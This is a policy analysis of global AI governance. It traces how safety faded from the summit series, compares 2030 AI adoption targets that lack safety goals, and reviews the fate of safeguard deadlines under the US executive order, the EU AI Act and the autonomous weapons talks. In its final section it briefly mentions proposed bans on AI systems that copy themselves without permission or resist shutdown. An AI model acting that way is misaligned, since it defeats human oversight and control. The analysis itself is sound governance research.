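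The ministers at Seoul also planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and they hoped to have proposals before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The Paris statement does not mention the thresholds, though officials may have done some of the work out of public view.

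The governments had set themselves a harder task than the companies had. A company could write a framework alone, and outsiders could check at the deadline whether it existed. Governments had to agree with each other on which risks count as severe, and they had only stated an ambition to do so. The next host also wanted a different kind of summit.

### What each host wanted to show

The French organisers ran five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. They promised "tangible action", including a showcase of 50 projects that would serve the Sustainable Development Goals, and described their aim as "a shift from science fiction to reality". The press kit does not explain which fears were science fiction, but people worried about loss of control could reasonably have thought the phrase referred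 to them. CEPA recalls that spending plans filled the main stage, including a French commitment of €109 billion.

NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) says the declaration closely matched the approach NDTV had reported India would push, which was built on access and affordability. India's IT minister called the summit a "grand success" and cited more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration Signed by US, Russia, China* (2026). *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the government magazine New India Samachar, reports a Guinness World Record for 250,946 people taking a Responsible AI Pledge within 24 hours. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

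On the last day of a summit, a minister can announce the total investment pledged and the number of pledge-takers, but better control of frontier models can't be totalled. Some of the money would have been promised without a summit, since companies and governments often save announcements for such events. The figures are therefore better evidence of what hosts wanted to display than of what the meetings caused.

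A host that cared about safety could also find countable results to announce. At the Seoul summit, co-hosts Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had signed safety commitments. The pressure to show results affects the form of the work, but the host chooses its subject.

The lasting harm was probably the loss of follow-up work. The first two summits each left safety work for the next one. Governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version came out ahead of Seoul, and Seoul gave companies and ministers tasks to finish before Paris. The Paris and New Delhi summits left no such work. At Paris, governments noted the company commitments without recording who had kept them, and the future meetings they mentioned did not include another summit in the series with work to finish. The New Delhi declaration sets no task with a date.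 Companies made two new commitments there, but one concerned evidence about AI use and jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Before Paris, Velasco and colleagues had warned that the series relied heavily on its hosts and that later hosts might lack the first hosts' expertise in frontier safety. They proposed giving the series a small permanent staff and a shared agenda.

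### Four explanations and their timing

The change of US administration does not fully explain why safety lost ground at the Paris summit, though it is the explanation that comes up most easily. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, and Vice President JD Vance used the event to attack Europe's "excessive regulation". But the leaders at Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The French working groups were also in place before Trump took office, since the organisers consulted 800 organisations and could hardly have done so in three weeks. The United States did not sign the Paris statement, so any French concessions to Washington were not enough to win its support.

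The new US administration better explains the New Delhi text than the Paris one. Its negotiators had a year to influence the New Delhi text, and the United States endorsed it. India wanted both Washington and Beijing to endorse it, and leaving out "safety" may have been a concession to achieve that. This is a guess, because the negotiations were private. Reuters reported that Washington did not immediately give a reason for refusing to sign in Paris. A spokesperson for Britain's prime minister said only that the country signs what is in its national interest, though CEPA says one complaint about the Paris text was that it did too little on security.

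Growing commercial competition is a poor explanation for why the change was so sharp. CEPA describes Paris as a contest over who could pay for computing power, but that race was already under way when 27 governments signed the Seoul statement in May 2024. Companies and governments had no obvious reason to become so much more competitive between then and the drafting of the Paris text.

Wider membership is a more plausible explanation. Governments without a frontier developer have less to contribute to a discussion of safety thresholds, and they may reasonably care more about getting access to the technology. As the number of signatories rose from 28 countries to 58 and then 89, mentions of risk declined. However, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which covered severe risks, despite having no frontier developer. Hosts also choose whom to invite,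 so membership partly depends on the host's plans.

Of the possible explanations, the hosts' interests best fit the timing. The agenda was widest where the host had said beforehand that it would be, and each host's text resembled its advance publicity. With only four summits, each with different hosts, this is at most a strong impression. The French and Indian governments were also responding to competition, so these causes overlap.

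### Was it right to broaden the agenda?

There is a good case for widening the summits' agenda. Velasco and colleagues wanted the series to keep frontier AI at its core, but they acknowledged that a summit about safety alone can seem preoccupied with the negatives and leave out the benefits that most countries want. A wider programme attracts more governments. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held outside the richer economies, and the United States, China and Russia supported its declaration. Any later agreement on frontier AI would need at least the United States and China.

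Broader work on AI capacity can also help with safety. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government with no such team could do little about a dangerous model.

Velasco and colleagues object that a very wide scope brings in many more companies and old arguments about matters such as social media, which makes cooperation on frontier AI harder. That seems right, but it is a reason to keep a place for safety in a wide programme rather than to keep the programme narrow. The New Delhi text has seven themes and could have included a paragraph on severe risks without removing any of them.

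The new agenda mostly did not swap distant dangers for present harms, a change that critics of "doomsday" talk might have counted as a success. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings commentary, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) argue that solidarity and societal impact were never central to the summits and now seem "fully sidelined". They describe the Paris and New Delhi meetings as moving away from both governance and safety, toward innovation and national champions. Civil society groups were kept out of the main discussions in New Delhi. The summit's only all-women panel, where the sociologist Alondra Nelson raised this problem, took place in a distant room during the last session of the last day.

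The date of the New Delhi summit excluded people because it coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers both ended up at events outside the official programme.

Alanoca and Okolo are advocates for the groups they say were left out, but the texts largely support their claim. Bias, privacy, fairness and human rights all appear in the Bletchley declaration, but none appears in New Delhi's. Paris is a partial exception. Its signatories wrote about jobs, energy use, gender equality and market concentration, so some present harms got more attention there as severe risks got less. In New Delhi, both kinds of concern gave way to adoption and access.

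### Safety returns outside the series

In autumn 2026, governments took up severe AI risks again without waiting for the next summit in the series. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report republished by Global Issues, describes the main steps. During the UN General Assembly's high-level week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call from Norway and Finland to control frontier models. On 9 November, a summit hosted by France's president, Emmanuel Macron, produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which 17 states and ten AI developers had endorsed by 20 November.

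On 23 November, António Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior US diplomat, Chinese experts and the heads of AI safety institutes, and planned no negotiated text. Guterres proposed a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, which Gill described as neither a treaty nor regulation. He called for agreement on it within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

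The comparison with 2017 exaggerates the speed of the change, because hardly any leader had a reason to mention AI then. A figure for 2025 would be more useful. Concerns about AI include jobs and disinformation as well as loss of control, but the two calls and the Bridgetown meeting were specifically about safety.

Most of the explanations for safety's decline still applied. Trump was still president. Macron, whose government had put access first in February 2025, was now hosting a meeting on safety. Commercial competition had not visibly eased, and the ten developers who endorsed the Paris Call were competing with each other. The summit calendar cannot have triggered the renewed attention to safety, because the series had no meeting between February 2026 and June 2027.

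AI itself had clearly changed. At the rate the UN's scientific panel estimated, the software tasks that agents can handle grew between eight-fold and about 38-fold in the 21 months between Macron's two summits. The most likely trigger is the arrival of much more capable models and the warnings that came with them. That would make this closer to a focusing event than to a scheduled window. In the UN's account, Gill spoke of "momentum" without naming its source, so the cause remains an inference from what else stayed the same.

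Scheduled meetings probably helped once the concern existed. The General Assembly meets every September, which let 135 leaders speak within the same week and made it obvious to each of them that the others were worried. The UN's July dialogue in Geneva had already put the panel's findings before governments. Safety institutes, which countries agreed at Seoul to expand and connect, supplied some of the people for Bridgetown. The early summits seem to have left behind institutions that were still useful after the series had moved on from safety.

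The renewed attention to safety is weaker than the original in some ways. The Norwegian and Finnish call has about as many state signatories as the Bletchley declaration, but the United States and China, which both signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which had a deadline that The Midas Project could check.

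The Geneva summit falls about seven months into Guterres's year. In August 2026, before the autumn meetings, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced the summit's two priorities: prosperity from AI, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The second priority returns safety to the host's stated aims, alongside trustworthiness and responsibility. The Swiss government says its framework is open enough to take in new developments, and it is running public consultations before the summit. Governments that want progress on frontier risks by November 2027 could use Geneva to review it, but the Swiss would have to agree to put that review on the programme.

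## What do the 2030 goals for AI count?

Each host chooses the agenda for its AI summit, but several governments have also made AI commitments that run for years. The numerical targets in these commitments mostly concern how widely people and firms use AI or how much computing power a country has. None of the main commitments sets a numerical target for making AI safer by a given year.

| Who set the goal | What the number counts | Target | Latest figure | Safety goal with a number and a year |
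|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Use of smart devices and AI agents, with no published definition | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | None on the same basis; 42.8% of people used generative AI in December 2025 | None |
| European Union | Firms using at least one of cloud computing, big data and AI | 75% by 2030 | 63.2% in 2025 (AI alone: 20.0%) | None |
| United Kingdom | Capacity of public AI supercomputers | 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030 | 21 in 2025 | None |
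| United Nations | 169 development targets, none of them about AI | Mostly 2030 | 36% of the targets with trend data on track or making moderate progress in 2026 | None |

António Guterres has proposed that all data centers run on renewable energy by 2030. This goal has a number and a year, but it is only a proposal, and it concerns electricity rather than safety.

### What each number measures

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The 70% and 90% figures are each a single penetration rate for AI agents and "new generation" smart devices, which include phones, computers, cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. According to *Intelligent everything*, an analysis of the policy by Australia's United States Studies Centre, officials have given no guidance on how they will measure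 these rates. They could therefore choose a definition after they know which one gives a good result.

The closest regular statistic is the number of people who use generative AI. China had 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8% of its population, up from 17.6% a year earlier (People's Daily Online, 2026). If the share kept rising at that pace, it would pass 70% in early 2027.

Safety is the last of the policy's 14 numbered areas of work. Officials are to guard against opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias, and to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The cabinet set no number or year for any of this, but it did not single safety out, because it set none for education, farming, health care or chips either. The two penetration rates are the only percentages in the policy.

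Chinese officials do keep a count related to safety. Companies must register generative AI services with the authorities, and had registered 748 by the end of 2025, according to a report cited by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). A target for registrations would be of little use, though, because the number rises mostly when companies launch more services.

The European Union wrote its target into law in December 2022, in the decision that set up its Digital Decade programme. A firm with a suitable cloud service and no AI counts towards the target, though commentators often shorten it to 75% of firms using AI (e.g. World Economic Forum, 2024). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys only firms with at least ten staff, so most European businesses are too small to appear in the figures.

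The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) tracks both versions. On current trends, 71.5% of firms will use at least one of the three technologies in 2030, and the EU will reach 75% in 2033. For AI alone, the forecast is 54% in 2030 and 75% no earlier than 2035. Such forecasts deserve some caution, since the one that the World Economic Forum reported in 2024 had 17% of firms using AI by 2030, and the actual share passed that in 2025.

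AI use was 7.7% in 2021, according to the European Commission, so it has more than doubled since the law passed. ChatGPT came out two weeks before the law passed and probably explains far more of the rise than the target does.

The law also lists general aims in Article 3, including protecting fundamental rights and making the EU more resilient to cyberattacks. The numbers are in Article 4, and the Commission has to set indicators for every target there but not for the general aims. None of the Article 4 targets concerns harm from AI.

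The EU's nearest equivalent to a countable safety goal is in a different law, the AI Act, which requires all 27 member states to name authorities to enforce its rules on AI systems. The Commission knew of only ten that had done so by late April 2026. This requirement is a legal duty rather than a 2030 target, and the number of authorities is a poor measure of how safe the systems are.

The European Commission had until 30 June 2026 to review the Digital Decade targets. In its June report, it said the review would come later in 2026, but its *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) now puts it in 2027.

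The UK's 2030 goal measures computing capacity. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promised to spend over £1 billion expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and companies, twentyfold by 2030. Capacity had already risen from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (quintillion calculations per second) between 2024 and 2025, according to the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), and it now has to grow by about 82% a year to meet the goal.

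Keir Starmer's government, which made the promise, left office in 2026, and its successor announced a new package in October. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the package is meant to spread AI's benefits, help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats. At the end of November, Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026) still described the twentyfold expansion as the roadmap's commitment.

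Capacity is easy to count, but it does not show who uses the machines or what for. The target is also an absolute number, while the same roadmap forecast that demand for computing at the frontier of AI would grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If that is right, Britain could hit its target and its capacity would still fall, relative to what frontier work needs, to about one five-hundredth of its present level.

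Ministers also guaranteed the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for severe risks, "dedicated" access to these machines, but did not say how much. They could easily have promised it a share of the machine hours each year. The inputs to work on loss of control are easy to count, so the difficulty of measuring the risk itself does not fully explain why ministers gave no amount.

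### The UN's goals as a frame for AI

The Sustainable Development Goals were adopted in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released, and do not mention AI. UN members still used them to frame their first general resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. The United States drafted the resolution, more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. It encourages governments to test AI systems for risks before and after release, but sets no numerical target or deadline for doing so. It covers only non-military AI.

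The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted that September, has five objectives. The first is to close digital divides and speed up progress on the development goals, and the last is AI governance. The compact lists the development goals that each commitment is supposed to serve. Its firmest promises concern access, such as connecting every school to the internet by 2030. On AI, governments agreed to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. They set no year for either to begin work, but both were running within two years.

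Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, assessed whether AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets. They divided the 17 goals among themselves, searched the published research on each, and had another team member review the results. They counted a link between AI and a target if they found at least one published study that supported it.

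In the 2020 paper "The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals", researchers concluded that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%), so it could do both for at least 24. For example, AI could help by finding poor areas in satellite images, and could hinder through the electricity that large computing centres use. Both shares fell when the researchers gave less weight to weaker evidence.

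The 79% is the share of targets for which some published evidence suggests AI could help, though it is often quoted as a measure of progress. A small pilot project and a proven national programme count the same. The researchers also warned that people who develop AI have an interest in publishing good results, and that harmful effects take longer to study. The 35% figure for harmful effects is therefore probably too low, or at least less reliable than the 79%.

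Loss of control over AI could also hardly affect the count. It would presumably hinder nearly every development target, but no target covers it and there is no past case to study. Researchers who start from a fixed list of goals can easily leave out a danger they take seriously. One member of the team, the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks.

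### What African governments write about AI

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied how African governments weigh AI's benefits and risks. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies of the African Union and of twelve countries, according to their introduction, though their list and table both have thirteen. They read every document in full and rated it for qualities such as tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. They decided against automated text analysis because the collection was too small and varied.

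All 14 strategies got the top rating for emphasis on development. Ratings for safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety in the strategy | Whose strategy |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Speeches tended to be weaker on safety than strategies were. Ethiopia's strategy got a fairly high rating, but its speeches and statements got a low one. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

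When governments did discuss risks, they wrote overwhelmingly about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology or increasingly capable frontier systems. The monitoring and international coordination these risks would require were largely absent.

The broad pattern is believable because the ratings for development hardly vary. The finding on longer-term risks is somewhat less certain because it depends on what counts as addressing them. Kenya's strategy, for example, covers "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms, which are fairly close to dependence and concentrated power. Iluobe and Selvan do not report whether two people rated the documents independently. They left out some material because of language and translation problems,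 and they acknowledge that public statements are a poor guide to what governments do. They didn't rate any governments outside Africa, so the study cannot show whether African governments neglect these risks more than others do, and they note that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first.

### The case for putting development first

Many governments have good reasons for this order of priorities. Roughly 600 million people in Africa have no electricity, and the Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu has said the continent should not even be talking about AI until that changes. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. A government in that position has very little influence over how companies in California or Hangzhou train their systems, but it can improve clinics, farm advice and schools,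 and there is some evidence that AI tools help in health care, agriculture and finance. Some of its citizens will die of causes that better services could prevent, so it is hard to argue that it should spend scarce money on a risk that richer countries are creating.

Targets for access and skills also make sense here, because without them the gains from AI would probably go mostly to countries that already have computing power and trained staff.

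Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but think it explains too little. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses have already reached Africa, so they need attention now. Governments are also choosing suppliers, infrastructure and standards now, and those choices will be hard to reverse. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions. Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between innovation and safety largely artificial.

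Some European data suggest that good rules might speed up AI adoption. Among EU firms that considered AI and decided against it, 53% cited unclear legal consequences and 49% cited worries about data protection and privacy. However, some of those firms may simply want fewer rules.

The development case seems strong on where most of the money should go, but it is a weaker reason to leave out longer-term risks altogether. Sending two officials to an international safety network costs very little compared with building a power grid, and they could draw on the work of larger teams.

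### Did the target years cause the omission?

The blank column in the first table includes China, the EU and Britain as well as Benin, so poverty does not explain it. Officials may have left out safety because they had to name a result for 2030 and could not count safety, or they may have wanted adoption from the start.

The evidence mostly favours the second explanation. All three governments handle AI safety outside their adoption plans. China has its filing rules, Britain has the AI Security Institute, and EU lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act at the same time as the Digital Decade targets. So a missing target doesn't mean that a government has no policy. The arrangement resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of keeping measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs.

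Governments with fewer institutions have less of this protection. Most African countries have no AI strategy, and where one exists, it may make up most of the country's AI policy. If the strategy leaves out a risk, there may be no other office to handle it.

Iluobe and Selvan also point to causes other than target years: scarce resources, optimism about AI, the influence of large technology companies, and the fact that near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit existing regulators. Their ratings would make it easy to check whether strategies with target years got lower safety ratings than strategies without them. With 14 documents the answer would be rough, and governments that set targets may differ in other ways, but a large gap would be worth knowing about.

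A target can affect what officials do later, even if it begins as a record of what they wanted. The Commission has proposed that national spending plans under the EU's next seven-year budget should help carry out its Digital Decade recommendations, and that a new competitiveness fund should address the gaps that its yearly reports identify. Gaps are easiest to identify where there is a numerical target, but the reports can also include aims without numbers. Of the nine recommendations on AI in the 2026 report, eight are about developing, spreading or learning to use it, and the ninth tells member states to set up the authorities that the AI Act requires.

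The target date probably matters most for the UN's goals. Governments set the list in 2015 and will not replace it before 2030, so a danger that became prominent in between cannot get its own target. Diplomats who care about such a danger have to present it as a development issue or work outside the list, as they did when they set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

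## What happens to AI safeguards when their deadlines arrive?

None of the main 2030 plans has a numerical goal for safety, but governments and campaigners have set dates for other AI safeguards. Several of those dates have arrived or soon will. This section looks at four cases: the US executive order on AI of October 2023, the EU's AI Act, the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and a call by scientists and public figures for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026.

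A safeguard counts here as met if the people responsible did roughly what they promised, even if a little late. It is met on paper if a document or legal duty exists but little has changed in practice. It is postponed if the people responsible set a later date, and lapsed if the date passed or someone cancelled the duty, and nothing comparable replaced it.

### The US executive order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It placed 150 requirements on federal bodies, according to *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, a project of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Many had deadlines, ranging from 30 to 540 days.

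On day 90 of the AI executive order, the White House announced that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due by then. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) looked for public evidence beyond the White House's own fact sheet. It confirmed 11 of the 21, judged eight to be in progress, and could not verify the other two. At day 180, it could confirm 49 (71%) of the 69 requirements that were due and that the White House called complete.

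Agencies probably did more than these figures suggest, since the researchers had only public evidence. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, reasonably did not publish details of its assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure. But the researchers also could not verify a claim that the Department of Transportation had set up a working group and asked its advisory bodies for advice on AI, which would have been easy to do and announce.

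The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could see internal documents. Its *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) reports that agencies had fully carried out all 13 requirements GAO checked. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted a GAO director who called this "a good news report" and said that GAO, unusually, had no recommendations.

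However, GAO had selected requirements with clear deliverables, such as convening a council or issuing guidance, and two of the 13 required officials only to "consider" something. GAO also counted requirements as fully met when the work was late. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, had until January 2024 to publish a framework for approving new tools and published it on 27 June. The White House budget office issued its guidance on agencies' use of AI on 28 March, 150 days after the order and the last day allowed. The true completion rate for dated tasks was probably between 71% and 100%, which is high for a government programme on this scale.

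Deadlines may not be the only reason agencies acted on the 2023 order. Stanford researchers had found weak and inconsistent implementation of three earlier federal AI measures, and Congress then held hearings. The researchers think that public scrutiny pushed agencies to act. The 2023 order also defined tasks more clearly than the earlier measures, assigned them to named officials and required more reporting.

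In the first 90 days, agencies created two task forces and published seven requests for information or comment, mostly to prepare for rules they would write later. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot programme to give researchers computing power. The requirement closest to a check on severe risks gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start making developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs and safety tests. This was harder to confirm because Commerce did not reveal details of what companies sent, but Stanford's researchers found enough public statements and independent reporting to mark the requirement as in progress. Commerce proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but never finalised it.

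Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, its 448th day, so no task with a 540-day deadline ever came due. The budget office's guidance was also withdrawn. According to GAO, the office then issued two new memoranda on speeding up agencies' use and purchase of AI.

Some of the work survived. The new guidance kept the chief AI officers that agencies had appointed under Biden and some safeguards for "high-impact" uses. The research computing programme continued. The Trump administration also kept the government's AI testing institute but removed "safety" from its name. The reporting duty on companies ended, but its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations now appears in New York's and Illinois's laws, whose drafters probably took it from Biden's order. The federal government returned to part of the subject after about 16 months. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that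 includes a performance monitoring requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

The management tasks were met, and several outlived the order. The company reporting requirement was met only formally, if at all, and then lapsed. Requirements with long deadlines are more likely to lapse this way, because a new president is more likely to take office before the deadline. Work on severe risks often needs rules, which take longer to write than memos.

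### The EU AI Act

The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and EU lawmakers staggered its duties over three years. They changed the later dates in 2026:

| Duties | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
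| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The bans came first because lawmakers considered the banned practices unacceptable whatever the precautions. These practices include social scoring, building face recognition databases by scraping images from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed six months later. These developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

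The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, mainly because the preparations were late. Europe's standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline to write technical standards for high-risk systems. The Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to cut costs for European companies, and digital rights groups accused it of weakening the law under industry pressure.

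The standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. A firm selling software that ranks job applicants must make it appropriately accurate and let people oversee it effectively. A firm that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Without a standard, both the firm and the regulator have to guess what "appropriate" means. Discrimination in hiring is usually classed as a near-term harm, and people can in principle count it, but in August 2026 there was still no agreed test for whether a given product had dealt with it.

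The Commission had planned to start the duties only after confirming that the standards and guidance were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member states dropped the readiness condition and made those dates the fixed start dates, largely so that companies would know when to comply. The duties will now start even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers vote for another delay.

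The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule despite similar problems. The code of practice that explains how to comply was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. That month, more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, but four months later proposed delaying only the high-risk rules.

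The date for general-purpose models was easier to keep. As with the ozone treaty, it helped that there were few producers. Probably a dozen or so companies make models above the 10²⁵ threshold, while thousands of firms sell or use high-risk systems. One EU office supervises the models, so no member state had to set up an authority first. A group of independent experts wrote the code in under a year, and developers could meet most of its demands by writing documents. The Commission also could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

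This result fits poorly with the claim that deadlines favour harms that can be counted. The code's safety chapter lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must assess, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. So EU rules on one of the hardest risks to measure took effect on time, while lawmakers postponed the rules on hiring, credit and policing. But the loss-of-control rules only require companies to assess the risk and write down a plan, and outsiders still cannot check whether the plan works.

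The general-purpose duties were met, though it is too early to tell how much is only on paper. The bans took legal effect on schedule, but most member states were so slow to name enforcement authorities that the bans may not have been enforced in much of the EU. After a public scandal over sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, lawmakers also used the 2026 changes to ban AI systems that make such images. They drafted and agreed the ban within months, and it is due to apply from 2 December 2026.

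### A treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026

The EU could vote to postpone its own law, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres could not make governments meet the date he chose for a treaty on autonomous weapons. These are generally understood as systems that select targets and apply force without human intervention. In July 2023, Guterres recommended that governments "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" banning those that work without human control, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. That October, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly repeated the request. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* argues that existing law restricts all weapons in general terms, but that states can disagree about how it applies to autonomous ones.

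The talks already had a forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 its expert group set itself an earlier target, to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", and missed it. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), an Associated Press story from August, reports that the UN and the ICRC repeated their appeal and called the convention's November conference in Geneva the clearest path to binding rules.

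Before the conference, seven countries proposed a draft treaty text in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the main committees proposed 2028 instead, according to Magnus Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows what happened to the wording in Geneva:

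| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", an idea few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
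| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but the outcome Løvold describes matches other accounts. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

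Negotiators reached a deal in the last hours by removing whatever remained in dispute, as the bargaining experiments suggested they might under a summit deadline. But the time pressure probably explains why the talks ran late into the night better than it explains the result. Another week of talks might have produced the same text, because Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

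The convention's consensus rule, which lets one member block a decision, seems more important than the date. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all of them belong to the convention, that is about three-quarters of its members, which might have been enough under a voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and most other governments disagreed, so measurement was not the main obstacle either.

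A treaty by 2026 is now out of reach. "Postponed" is the best label for this deadline, although governments have postponed only the drafting and have not promised that a treaty will follow. Three days after the conference, Guterres again urged governments to start negotiating a binding treaty, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), which mentions no new target year.

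The deadline was missed, but it still led to some useful work. Between the first call and the conference, the UN collected the views of more than 73 countries in one report, and the General Assembly put the weapons on its agenda (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so governments that want a binding treaty could negotiate one there without Russia and the United States. They could also negotiate one among themselves, but a treaty made without Russia and the United States by either route would not bind two of the most important military powers.

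### Red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures had signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross, and on ways to enforce them. The organisers left the choice of limits to governments but suggested examples, such as bans on letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and on releasing systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down.

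The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. That gave them about 15 months, whereas members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on a treaty. Two days after the launch, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The declaration from the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 mentioned neither risk nor a prohibition.

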